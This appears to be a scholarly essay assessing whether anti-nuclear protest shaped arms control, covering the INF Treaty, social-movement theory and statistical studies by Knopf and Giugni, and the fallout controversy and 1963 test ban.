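Soviet decline convincingly explains why Moscow wanted relief from the arms race, but it explains less well when relief came. Politburo records show Soviet leaders worrying about their relative power as early as 1980. The historian Mark Kramer objects that none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have taken his liberalising steps. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that retreat had already begun. Leonid Brezhnev lectured his generals about costs in 1982, and he and his colleagues had ruled out invading Poland.

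Trachtenberg thinks this reply should go further. In December 1981 Yuri Andropov, who would succeed Brezhnev, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out of Poland even if the opposition movement Solidarity took control. Trachtenberg suggests that economic weakness may have moderated Soviet policy since the 1960s. If so, it was a more powerful cause than Brooks and Wohlforth claimed, but it explains the timing of the INF Treaty less well, because by 1987 the pressure had already lasted twenty years. They can answer that each further year of stagnation made it harder to believe the slump was temporary. That explains growing alarm, but the alarm did not lead everyone to the same policy. In the early 1980s senior officers wanted a crash programme in microelectronics like the one that had built Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Wohlforth says that appeasing the United States was the best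 response to decline, not the only possible one.

Cost does not explain the choice of zero either. The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were only a few per cent of the two arsenals, and capping them or cutting the much larger conventional forces would also have saved money. The idea of zero came from an offer Reagan had made in 1981. The peace-through-strength view explains the outcome better because, as Griffith points out, Reagan had new missiles to trade. But it would also need to explain why the United States had made an offer that some of its own officials expected Moscow to refuse.

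The decline argument best explains the one-sided terms towards the end. By the summer of 1991 Gorbachev hoped for Western aid and wanted to settle START quickly. But he had agreed to halve the SS-18s in October 1986, before the economy began to collapse. He knew the exchange was uneven and complained to James Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He accepted it partly because he thought small advantages meaningless when either side could destroy the other. A realist would expect a weak state to care more about such advantages. Gorbachev also hoped that Western opinion would push Washington to make concessions in return. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that he misread the West, because pressure on American officials had passed its peak.

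### Did a frightening build-up help?

The build-up alarmed Soviet leaders as well as Western publics. According to Knopf, the KGB became convinced in 1981 that the Reagan administration might launch a surprise attack, and in the autumn of 1983 it concluded that preparations could be in their final stages. Officers leaked word of the scare to the British and American governments, which took steps to reassure Moscow. Research on coercion also gives reason for doubt. Knopf reports that threats to make a state change its behaviour fail more often than they succeed, especially when giving in would endanger the state's survival. A government under threat needs some assurance that concessions will make it safer. Knopf therefore credits the end of the Cold War to a mixture of firmness and reassurance, along with popular campaigns and Gorbachev's rise to power.

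The build-up may still have helped arms control in a way Bush's remark leaves out, by provoking the protests that Haig wanted to answer.

Leffler's view of Reagan falls between the peace-through-strength account, which makes him a hero, and the decline argument, which makes him a bystander. He calls Reagan Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". In his view Reagan mattered most because he hated nuclear weapons and was good at dealing with people, while the build-up and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, were secondary. Gorbachev said in 1999 that the Soviet side had not feared the shield. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought American rearmament had perhaps played "no role whatsoever" in Soviet decisions. Leffler admits that many other Soviet officials said the opposite. Men who had made large concessions also had reason to deny that anyone had forced them.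 But their account fits the spending record, which shows no great Soviet effort to match Reagan's build-up.

Leffler also doubts that there was a plan to defeat the Soviet Union. According to the Soviet specialist Jack Matlock, nobody at meetings of senior officials in late 1983 proposed trying to bring it down. Reagan later told his advisers that Gorbachev must not be embarrassed. This is hard to reconcile with Crowe's remark about Soviet forces, unless the president and his negotiators wanted different things, as they probably did. Reagan's reputation for toughness also helped, because Gorbachev believed that any deal Reagan made would hold in the United States.

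If Leffler is right that Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders from his first days in office, protesters did not need to persuade him, but they could still affect what he had to bargain with. Leffler finds that in the second term Reagan's advisers talked far more often about the limits Congress put on defence spending than about having the Soviet Union on the run.

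## The view that protest works only under certain conditions

Many political scientists and sociologists think protest works only with help from sympathetic officials who have power over the policy, or with a public that already agrees with the protesters. For example, if Congress could limit Reagan's weapons spending, protesters could affect his policy without changing his mind, by going to legislators who controlled the money and already had doubts about the budget.

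This view is plausible, but it is easy to fit to any outcome. Most successful campaigns had some ally in government, and a historian who knows that a campaign succeeded will usually find one. The view explains outcomes only if we can identify the allies and favourable conditions without first checking which campaigns succeeded.

### What counts as success

In the 1950s sociologists tended to treat protest as an irrational reaction to social stress, so they had little reason to ask whether it succeeded. William Gamson studied that question in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), using a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged American authorities between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether the authorities came to treat each group as legitimate, which he called acceptance, and whether the group or the people it spoke for got some of what it wanted, which he called new advantages.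 He described a group as co-opted if it won only acceptance and pre-empted if it won only new advantages.

According to *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni, 2008), Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Centralised groups that avoided splits also did well, as did groups that used force, but groups that suffered violence did worse. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and concluded that broad national crises mattered, while organisation and tactics made no difference. Other reanalyses supported Gamson's findings, and one linked success to specific, limited goals.

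If Goldstone is right, even a well-run campaign for a test ban may have had to wait for something like the Cuban missile crisis, while if Gamson is right, the campaign gained from concentrating on one issue. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements, argue that governments often make concessions to end disorder and withdraw them once it is over. A ratified treaty is harder to withdraw than a welfare payment, so campaigners may do better with a modest treaty than with a generous promise.

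In a 1986 comparison of movements against nuclear power in four democracies, Herbert Kitschelt distinguished three kinds of effect. Procedural effects give a movement access to decisions, much like Gamson's acceptance, and substantive effects change policy. Structural effects change the political conditions in which the movement acts, for example by bringing down a government. The rise of the West German Greens was a structural effect, regardless of what happened to the missiles.

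Edwin Amenta and his colleagues studied the Townsend movement, which from 1934 demanded that the government pay $200 a month to Americans over sixty. The movement never won that pension, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. Amenta's group set out four explanations for what movements achieve. One attributes the result to the movement's own strength, another to economic conditions, with no role for protest, and a third to the political situation. The group preferred the fourth, political mediation, in which a movement needs numbers and organisation but the political situation determines what it gains from them.

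Marco Giugni turns these ideas into three testable models. In the direct model, protest changes policy without outside help. In the indirect model, protest wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy. In the joint model, protest changes policy only when it is strong and has outside support at the same time. Wittner's argument that the movement drives opinion fits the indirect model, and Freeman's argument that activists need allies in government fits the joint model. If Wittner is right, opinion should shift after the marches begin, while Freeman could be right even if opinion does not change.

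Giugni also expects some demands to be harder to win than others. Governments have less freedom in foreign policy, where other states constrain them, and they resist most when a demand threatens the core interests of the state. Peace movements face both obstacles. Campaigns against nuclear power threaten important interests but concern domestic policy, and many environmental campaigns ask for things most people already favour.

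### How protest could reach a president

Jeffrey Knopf applied this kind of thinking to nuclear weapons. As a student he had organised for the Freeze, and he had then worked as an intern for a group opposing the MX missile. He began graduate school curious whether any of it had made a difference. His Stanford dissertation of 1991, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, covers the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations during the protests against testing, and the Reagan administration during the Freeze and a later campaign to ban all nuclear tests. Knopf identifies four mechanisms, each of which depends on something protesters do not control:

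1. **Elections.** Activism combines with wider public worry, and the president or his party comes to fear losing votes. This requires that many voters already share the worry.
2. **Debate among elites.** Activism breaks the consensus behind the president's policy, or it changes which side can win a vote in Congress. The president then has to offer something to get his programme through. This requires legislators or experts with doubts of their own.
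3. **Rivalry inside the government.** Activists and their experts produce ideas that some officials find useful in arguments with other officials. This requires an agency or adviser who already wants to move in the same direction.
4. **Foreign governments.** Another government, especially the Soviet one, aims its public diplomacy at the same audience as the activists. The president then pays a higher price for refusing its offers. This requires a foreign leader who wants to make such offers.

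Knopf found that protest had an effect in every case, though how and how much varied. But he had chosen periods of active protest, so the cases cannot show what presidents did without it. *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) expands the work into a study of American decisions to enter arms talks, and adds a statistical test and a case study of the protests against ABMs in the late 1960s.

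In a retrospective conference paper, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) argues that protest can affect arms control at particular stages. It can put arms control in general on the agenda, which was the main achievement of the Freeze. Like Cortright, he thinks protest led Reagan to begin talks sooner, and he adds that it made officials work faster on their own proposals. Protest can also promote one particular proposal. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own schemes, such as Atoms for Peace, and was not naturally inclined to halt nuclear tests. Protest at home and abroad led his administration to make a test halt a priority.

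Knopf found that protest could affect whether governments negotiated, but once talks became serious, protesters had little influence over the details, which diplomats and the military mostly settled. Protesters could help again at the end by working with a sympathetic president to win the Senate's consent. Knopf limits the claim to Cold War talks between the superpowers, and he wrote a separate article on how European protest helped bring about the INF Treaty. His claim may therefore be weaker where the weapons stood on the territory of an ally that could refuse them.

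Knopf has since suggested a slower kind of influence. When protest forces a government into talks, officials have to write briefing papers and hold meetings, and leaders may learn things about nuclear war that they would otherwise have avoided thinking about. He calls this speculation, and this influence would be very hard to detect because leaders rarely record what prompted them to learn something.

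### The same public opinion in different states

Knopf's book starts from work on "domestic structure", the idea that a country's institutions determine how much public opinion influences its leaders. The best-known comparison is Thomas Risse-Kappen's 1991 article, *Public Opinion, Domestic Structure, and Foreign Policy in Liberal Democracies*, which covers the United States, France, West Germany and Japan in the 1980s. All four governments faced the same Soviet policies and broadly similar trends in mass opinion, but they responded differently. Risse-Kappen concluded that the effect of public opinion depends less on the issue, or on what people think about it, than on political institutions and how elites build coalitions.

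Political institutions could affect how much influence protest had on policy. American campaigners could lobby hundreds of members of Congress, who voted on weapons budgets and did not owe their seats to the president. French campaigners faced a strong president who largely controlled nuclear policy. In West Germany, governments depended on coalitions between parties, so a movement that changed one party's policy could threaten the government.

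Risse-Kappen's four countries are too few to prove that institutions made the difference, because the countries also differed in other ways. France had its own nuclear weapons and hosted no American missiles, while West Germany would have been a battlefield in any European war. These differences could explain the governments' policies without any role for their institutions. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that the same level of public concern always produces the same amount of restraint, since countries with similar public opinion adopted different policies.

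According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Soviet leaders were more likely to hear protest through their dealings with Western scientists and campaigners.

### Why protest peaks when policy turns hostile

Meyer (1993) begins *Peace Protest and Policy* by asking why protest against American nuclear policy rose and fell enormously over four decades while the policy itself stayed fairly stable. If people protested simply because the weapons were dangerous, protest should have been much steadier.

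Meyer argues that protest depends on divisions among experts. Specialists who disagree with a policy usually stay quiet in public because they expect officials to listen to them. When a government drops arms control or adopts alarming weapons, the specialists who lose the argument also lose their access to officials. Meyer draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losing side in a political fight has an interest in drawing in onlookers. The dissenting experts take their case to the public, which makes it respectable to worry. Churches, schools and professional bodies then join in, using the sermons, courses and conferences they already know how to organise.

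The cycle reverses when the government responds. Officials moderate their language or reopen talks, the experts regain influence, and the coalition's members find that they agree on little beyond a slogan. Policy often ends up close to where it stood before the cycle began. On this view, protest in the 1980s mainly restored arms control after Reagan's officials had abandoned it.

Meyer's theory fits the 1980s better than the 1950s. There was no settled arms control to restore before 1963, so a return to earlier policy cannot explain the test ban. The theory can explain why protest began, since Meyer counts the discovery of new dangers such as fallout among the triggers, but not why it ended in a new policy. He does point to one lasting result of that period, the separate arms control agency that the government set up in 1961 under several kinds of political pressure. Its staff kept arms control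 under discussion inside the government after the protests subsided. In Knopf's terms, these officials were the sort of insiders who could use a later movement's ideas.

Meyer's cycle also makes it harder to judge whether protest changed policy. If protest peaks when policy is most hostile, policy is likely to soften afterwards even if the protest does nothing, because extremes seldom last. Historians who look only at the following years will therefore give protest too much credit, while those who compare protest and policy in the same year will give it too little, because the biggest marches will coincide with the biggest military budgets.

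### What the statistical tests measured

Two sets of statistical tests appear to give opposite answers. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) examined when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Using a multivariate analysis, which weighs several possible causes together, he found that protest was a statistically significant source of decisions to seek talks, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the pattern. The finding doesn't show that the effect was large or that the talks achieved anything. Knopf uses it to argue against scholars who treat domestic politics only as an obstacle to agreement, or who assume that the public merely reacts to its leaders.

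Giugni compared ecology, antinuclear-power and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. *Social Protest and Policy Change*, the University of Geneva's guide to his data, describes how he counted protests reported in one newspaper per country: the *New York Times*, the *Corriere della Sera* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He used only Monday issues, plus Sunday issues for the United States, and compared yearly totals from 1975 to 1995 with figures for policy, public opinion and the strength of political allies.

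For the United States, Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, measured ecology policy by the Environmental Protection Agency's share of federal spending, energy policy mainly by the nuclear share of electricity, and peace policy by the defence share of federal spending. He then tested whether protest in one year was associated with a change in policy the next. The table gives some of his results as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and values near 1 or −1 mean a very close one. Success would appear as a positive coefficient for the ecology movement and a negative one for the anti-nuclear-power and peace movements.

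| What Giugni related to policy a year later | Ecology | Nuclear power | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest alone | 0.02 | −0.31 | 0.45* |
| Protest combined with supportive statements by politicians | 0.48** | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| Protest combined with favourable public opinion | 0.17 | −0.49* | 0.35 |
| All three combined | 0.66*** | −0.44* | 0.29 |

*Significant at the 10 per cent level; ** at 5 per cent; *** at 1 per cent. Each test used between 16 and 20 yearly observations.*

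The ecology and nuclear-power results fit the joint model, though the nuclear ones only just. The one significant result for the peace movement is the opposite of what the model predicts, since defence spending grew faster after years with more protest. Reverse causation can explain this without protest causing rearmament. Reagan's build-up provoked protest and then continued for several years, and a one-year lag cannot remove this reverse effect. Meyer's theory would lead us to expect this pattern.

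Another of Giugni's tests found that politicians made more pro-peace statements after years with more peace protest, a result again significant at the 10 per cent level. These statements had no clear relationship with defence spending. Protest seems to have influenced what officials paid attention to and said, but there is no sign that it affected the budget.

Giugni acknowledges a weakness in his combined measures. He multiplied protest by a measure of support without also including each separately, so the combined figure can be high even if only one of them mattered. His other measure of support was the Democrats' share of seats in Congress. Combining it with peace protest gave 0.45, the same figure as for protest alone. The Democrats' share changed much less from year to year than protest did, so multiplying by it added little information.

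The peace movement fared no better in Italy and Switzerland. In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) report that it had no effect in any of the three countries in any test that the data allowed. But neither Italy nor Switzerland had its own nuclear weapons, and Switzerland was outside NATO, so their defence budgets are weak evidence about whether protest affected nuclear arms control.

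Giugni and Yamasaki then reanalyzed the same material with qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the combination of conditions present in each. They picked out 30 periods of unusually high or low protest and classed allies, opinion and policy change as either present or absent. They looked for policy changes two years later, or five years later for nuclear power.

| Movement | Policy change after high protest | Policy change after low protest |
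|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 periods |
| Nuclear power | 1 of 4 periods | 1 of 4 periods |
| Peace | 1 of 6 periods | 5 of 7 periods |

Military policy changed mostly when the peace movement was quiet. In the United States it did not change after the protests of 1981–83, but it did after the quiet years of 1987–89. This may mean that the protests achieved nothing and the budget fell because the Cold War ended. It may also mean that the protests took longer than two years to have an effect, in which case the method counts a delayed success as change without protest.

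Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that mobilisation alone never brought about policy change, but their coding makes this less secure. In two of the three successful ecology periods, they recorded neither allies nor favourable opinion, which looks very much like protest succeeding alone. One of these was the United States in 1987–90, when Democrats held 59 per cent of the seats in Congress and 58 per cent of Americans wanted more spending on the environment. Both figures fell just below the cut-offs for allies and favourable opinion, and slightly lower cut-offs would have made the period a case of protest succeeding with strong support. The comparison between countries is equally fragile, since the joint model fitted the United States best in the first study and Italy best in the second.

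### What a null result can show

Giugni's failure to find an effect of peace protest on American defence spending can rule out a large, regular, quick effect, but not a modest or occasional one. His American series had at most about 20 yearly observations. If protest influenced later policy with a correlation of 0.3, a moderate effect by the standards of social science, a study of 20 independent years would detect it at the lenient 10 per cent level only about one time in three, by the usual approximation. The years were not fully independent either, because each budget resembles the one before it, so the real chance was probably lower.

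He argues that his tests, if anything, favour the protesters, because he left out control variables such as the state of the economy, and adding controls usually shrinks a relationship. That is often true, but it need not be here. The control he most needed was the international situation, because tension raises both protest and military spending. Including it might have reduced the peace movement's positive coefficient to zero or even made it negative.

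Giugni's choice of outcome, the share of spending that goes to defence, matters more than the number of years in his data. The INF Treaty removed so small a part of the arsenals that it would hardly show in that share. The test ban came 12 years before the data begin, so it would not show at all. Giugni defends the measure by arguing that arsenals need large budgets, but he grants that it is an indirect guide to what peace campaigners wanted.

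Research on environmental protest shows how much the choice of outcome matters. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes doctoral student Jon Agnone's study of 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. He found that protest did more to get these laws passed than working inside the system. Giugni found no relationship between ecology protest alone and environmental spending. Both studied environmental protest in the United States over partly the same years, but Agnone counted laws and Giugni measured spending.

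Yearly counts also miss effects that take other forms. A review of Giugni's *Social Protest and Policy Change* uses the movement against the Vietnam War as an example. It is almost impossible to link the number of protests to war spending or casualties, but memoirs and archives show that the movement helped end conscription and make later governments much more cautious about sending troops abroad for long periods.

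Knopf's positive result and Giugni's null result can both be right, since Knopf tested whether protest led the United States to open talks and Giugni tested whether it led the country to spend less on defence. Knopf's test has the opposite weakness to Giugni's, because it measures the stage at which his own theory says protest has the most influence. American governments also opened strategic talks only a few times during the Cold War, so one or two doubtful cases could greatly affect his result.

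### Talks or unilateral disarmament

Campaigners made very different demands, and the theories are most useful for comparing how likely each was to succeed. The table applies each theory to a demand that a government open talks with its enemy, and to a demand that it give up its own nuclear weapons whatever the enemy does, as CND asked of Britain.

| Theory | Demand for talks | Demand for unilateral disarmament |
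|---|---|---|
| Gamson and the reanalyses of his data | A single, limited goal, which helps | A single goal, but a very large one |
| Amenta | Allies exist in most governments | Allies have to win office first |
| Giugni | Foreign policy, but leaves the weapons in place | Threatens a core interest of the state |
| Knopf: elections | Refusing may cost votes | Agreeing may cost votes |
| Knopf: elite debate | Legislators can trade votes on weapons for talks | Few legislators will vote to scrap the whole arsenal |
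| Knopf: rivalry inside government | Diplomats and arms control officials want the work | Hardly any official gains |
| Knopf: foreign governments | The enemy can accept in public | The enemy can wait and offer nothing |
| Meyer | Officials can agree quickly, and protest then fades | Officials can offer talks instead |

All of these accounts expect a demand for talks to do better than a demand for disarmament. The electoral obstacle to disarmament is especially hard to remove because it comes from party competition. Acton (2010) expects that governments with rival parties would be accused of weakness and carelessness even if they took the last steps to zero under an international agreement, since an opposition can always say that the inspections should have been stricter. A government that disarmed alone could not point to any inspections. Meyer adds that officials found it fairly easy to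 defeat antinuclear movements by replacing the fear of war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. The Freeze campaigners asked for a mutual halt largely to prevent officials from responding that way.

Giugni's theory gives one reason to expect protest to win unilateral disarmament more easily than arms talks. He thinks foreign policy is hard to change because other states constrain it, but a country can disarm without another state's agreement, while talks need a partner. This advantage is small, because being able to disarm alone does not make a government want to.

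The demand for talks also succeeds more easily because it requires less of a government, which can open negotiations, keep every missile and let the talks run for years. The talks before the test ban lasted eight years. On Meyer's account, agreeing to talks may even end the protest needed to secure a treaty.

The two demands were seldom separate. Meyer points out that the coalition against ABMs included people who wanted to protect deterrence and people who hoped to end the arms race. Officials facing crowds that called for disarmament may have seen talks as a moderate response. If so, the people who demanded disarmament helped bring about the talks, although their demand would count as a failure in a tally of demands granted.

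## Fear of fallout and the 1963 test ban

A ban on nuclear tests was the kind of limited, mutual demand that should do well according to theories of protest. People could also understand the danger of fallout without knowing anything about strategy. A treaty followed, but its timing is hard to explain. In 1959, the United States first offered a ban that would have allowed underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Anyone who credits the public with the treaty has to explain how the public helped change the Soviet position by the summer of 1963.

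### How fallout became a public issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons (8 million tons of TNT) and got 15, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents, includes a military study from that May which found that such a bomb would contaminate about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life.

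Bravo's fallout reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap as well as the *Lucky Dragon*. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist von Hippel (2024) writes that the American government hushed up what had happened to the islanders, many of whose children later developed thyroid tumours. It could not hide what had happened to the fishermen, who came home with radiation sickness and a contaminated catch, and one of whom died.

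Large explosions throw about half of their radioactivity into the stratosphere, and it sinks slowly over the whole world. This made tests on remote islands a domestic issue in countries thousands of miles away. Strontium-90, one of the products, has a half-life of about 30 years and collects in bones and teeth because the body absorbs it much as it does calcium. Volunteers in St. Louis gathered 320,000 baby teeth, and scientists easily measured the strontium-90 in them. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the Kennedy Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

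Nobody could say with confidence how many people fallout would harm. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American tests, denied that they damaged health, although its own internal studies raised doubts about the food supply. The chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov separately estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually cause millions of serious illnesses. A 2001 American government study tentatively attributed more than 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States to the tests of the 1950s. The estimates are far apart partly because Pauling and Sakharov counted illnesses worldwide over thousands of years. Scientists also still disagree about the effect of very small doses of radiation.

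Pauling's petition against testing, which 2,000 scientists had signed in 1957, grew to 11,000 signatures, and a Senate subcommittee later questioned him about Communist help. In November 1957, SANE introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement written by Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, and signed by 48 prominent Americans. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, the advertisement presented an end to testing as a way to stop contamination and as "a place to begin" on controlling weapons in general.

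### The halt of 1958

President Eisenhower had seen the appeal of a halt to testing within weeks of Bravo. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May 1954. But the Pentagon and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought that the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

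At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping nuclear tests on its own. A month later John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked his disarmament advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He thought the country could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies if it refused all arms control. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) quotes his warning to Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is." In August he offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries carried out some last tests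 before stopping.

This is the best evidence in the case that the public changed what a government did. The president and his secretary of state cited public opinion as a reason in private, before the decision, and against the advice of the officials in charge of the weapons.

Most of this pressure seems to have come from abroad. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a collection of old polls, shows that 64 per cent of Americans in April 1957 wanted their country to stop testing if every other country did. A year later, just after the Soviet Union announced its own halt, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop, without mentioning that condition. Only 28 per cent said yes and 60 per cent said no.

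Eisenhower also had military reasons to think the United States could accept a halt. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that by the end of the year the country should lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, and that inspectors could police a ban. When Strauss protested, Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". So he had his own reasons to dislike an open-ended arms race. But the American lead was a reason to accept a halt at any time, and the Soviet announcement and the fear of isolation made one urgent.

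### The return to testing

The halt lasted almost three years. Eisenhower formally let it lapse at the end of 1959 but voluntarily kept tests suspended. By the summer of 1961 the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were pressing the new president, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing. He delayed because of the likely reaction abroad, and in July he ordered preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962". A few days later he told the National Security Council that the United States "should clearly resume testing fairly soon, but the UN problem is a serious one".

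The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), published by the American defence research organisation CNA, attributes the failure of the test ban talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test, and each side's wish to look better than the other. A Soviet diplomat at the UN also cited Kennedy's military build-up and the much larger number of American tests when speaking to an American colleague.

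Public opinion restrained Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, very little. When Sakharov argued that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. In October the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviets exploded it on 30 October. Women Strike for Peace held its first demonstrations two days later.

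After the third Soviet explosion Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked his UN ambassador. He waited until 25 April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere, and even then he worried about one planned for Nevada, because photographers might catch the mushroom cloud. Adrian Fisher, the arms control official, remembered the pickets as one cause of the delay. Documents from the time mention the UN, Japan and India more often than the pickets. Domestic pressure favoured testing, and in a 1963 Louis Harris poll 82 per cent of Americans approved of Kennedy's decision to resume it.

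### The quarrel over inspections

A test in the open air releases debris that aircraft can sample from outside the country. An underground explosion is detectable mainly as a tremor, much like that of a small earthquake. Western and Soviet scientists agreed in 1958 that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). Their report did not settle who would staff the posts or decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

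The technical case for a test ban then weakened. In January 1959 the American government announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from tests. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to come out. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation also calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavern would send out a much weaker signal, a theory known as decoupling. In principle a 100-kiloton test might look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton bomb would have needed a cavern of a million cubic metres, and some advisers doubted that anyone could dig it, but the theory survived close checking. After a briefing on these problems Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

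Both sides moved over the next four years, though never at the same time.

| Period | American and British position on inspections in the USSR each year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | As few as 12 | 3, then none by November |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | A complete ban still preferred, no number offered | None |

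In early 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev were two or three inspections a year apart, which makes their failure to agree look almost accidental. There had also been a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean denied it and the interpreter supported him. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three, and he felt cheated when the Americans asked for more.

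The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he added in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In the United States, conservative senators wanted a system no one could cheat, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing under any system. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have produced a treaty.

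A ban that left out underground tests made the quarrel unnecessary. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC and wanted to keep testing, was the idea's early champion in Washington. When he proposed it in January 1959, Dulles called it politically impossible because the Soviet Union could break off the talks and leave the United States to take the blame. Fear of world opinion therefore delayed the compromise that later became the treaty. Eisenhower offered a version of it that April, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered it again in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev was still rejecting it out of hand in the spring of 1963, about six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had made both him and Kennedy keener on an agreement, but it was not enough by itself to make him accept this one.

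### Norman Cousins in Moscow

In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to speak to Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins, by then co-chair of SANE, visited Kennedy before leaving, and Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December. Five days later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections.

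After the quarrel over Dean's figure, Kennedy sent Cousins back to Khrushchev. The two talked for six hours at Khrushchev's country house in April 1963. Khrushchev accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins urged Kennedy to make a speech offering an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he accepted a ban that left out underground tests.

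Wittner treats Cousins's role as proof that a citizens' movement helped bring about the treaty. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, also thinks historians have overlooked Cousins, but grants that his part was small.

Cousins mattered more as a go-between than as a protester. Kennedy already wanted a treaty when he picked Cousins to carry the message, so these missions are poor evidence that protest changed Kennedy's mind. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were also exchanging secret letters that spring, and those letters produced the agreement to meet in Moscow. SANE helped by giving Cousins a standing that a magazine editor would otherwise have lacked, because Khrushchev could believe that a leader of the campaign against the bomb was not simply repeating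 the State Department's position.

### Germany, China and the American lead

The main rival explanation for the test ban is that the superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg (2020), in *A constructed peace*, first published in 1999, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could both live with Europe as it was, and that the real source of conflict was German power, above all the possibility of a West German bomb. On this account, the test ban was part of a largely unwritten settlement in 1963, under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop threatening West Berlin.

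West Germany's nuclear status was not fully settled before then. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) explains that in 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had renounced developing nuclear weapons within the country, as a condition of joining NATO and rearming. By the early 1960s, though, the United States was promoting a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with mixed crews in which West Germans would have had a limited say. Soviet leaders saw it as a step towards a German bomb. Signing a test ban would create another obstacle to West Germany getting one.

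Adenauer was furious that the Americans had not consulted him, but his complaint was that East Germany could also sign and so gain recognition. Time's *Cold War* reported the same worry in Bonn during the talks. He may have kept quiet about weapons out of tact, so Trachtenberg's reading remains plausible, though Adenauer's reaction does not confirm it. Another difficulty is that the superpowers went on arguing about the Multilateral Force after the treaty, and CNA dates their understanding on it to 1964–66. If the German question was the main reason for the test ban, the treaty left much of it unresolved.

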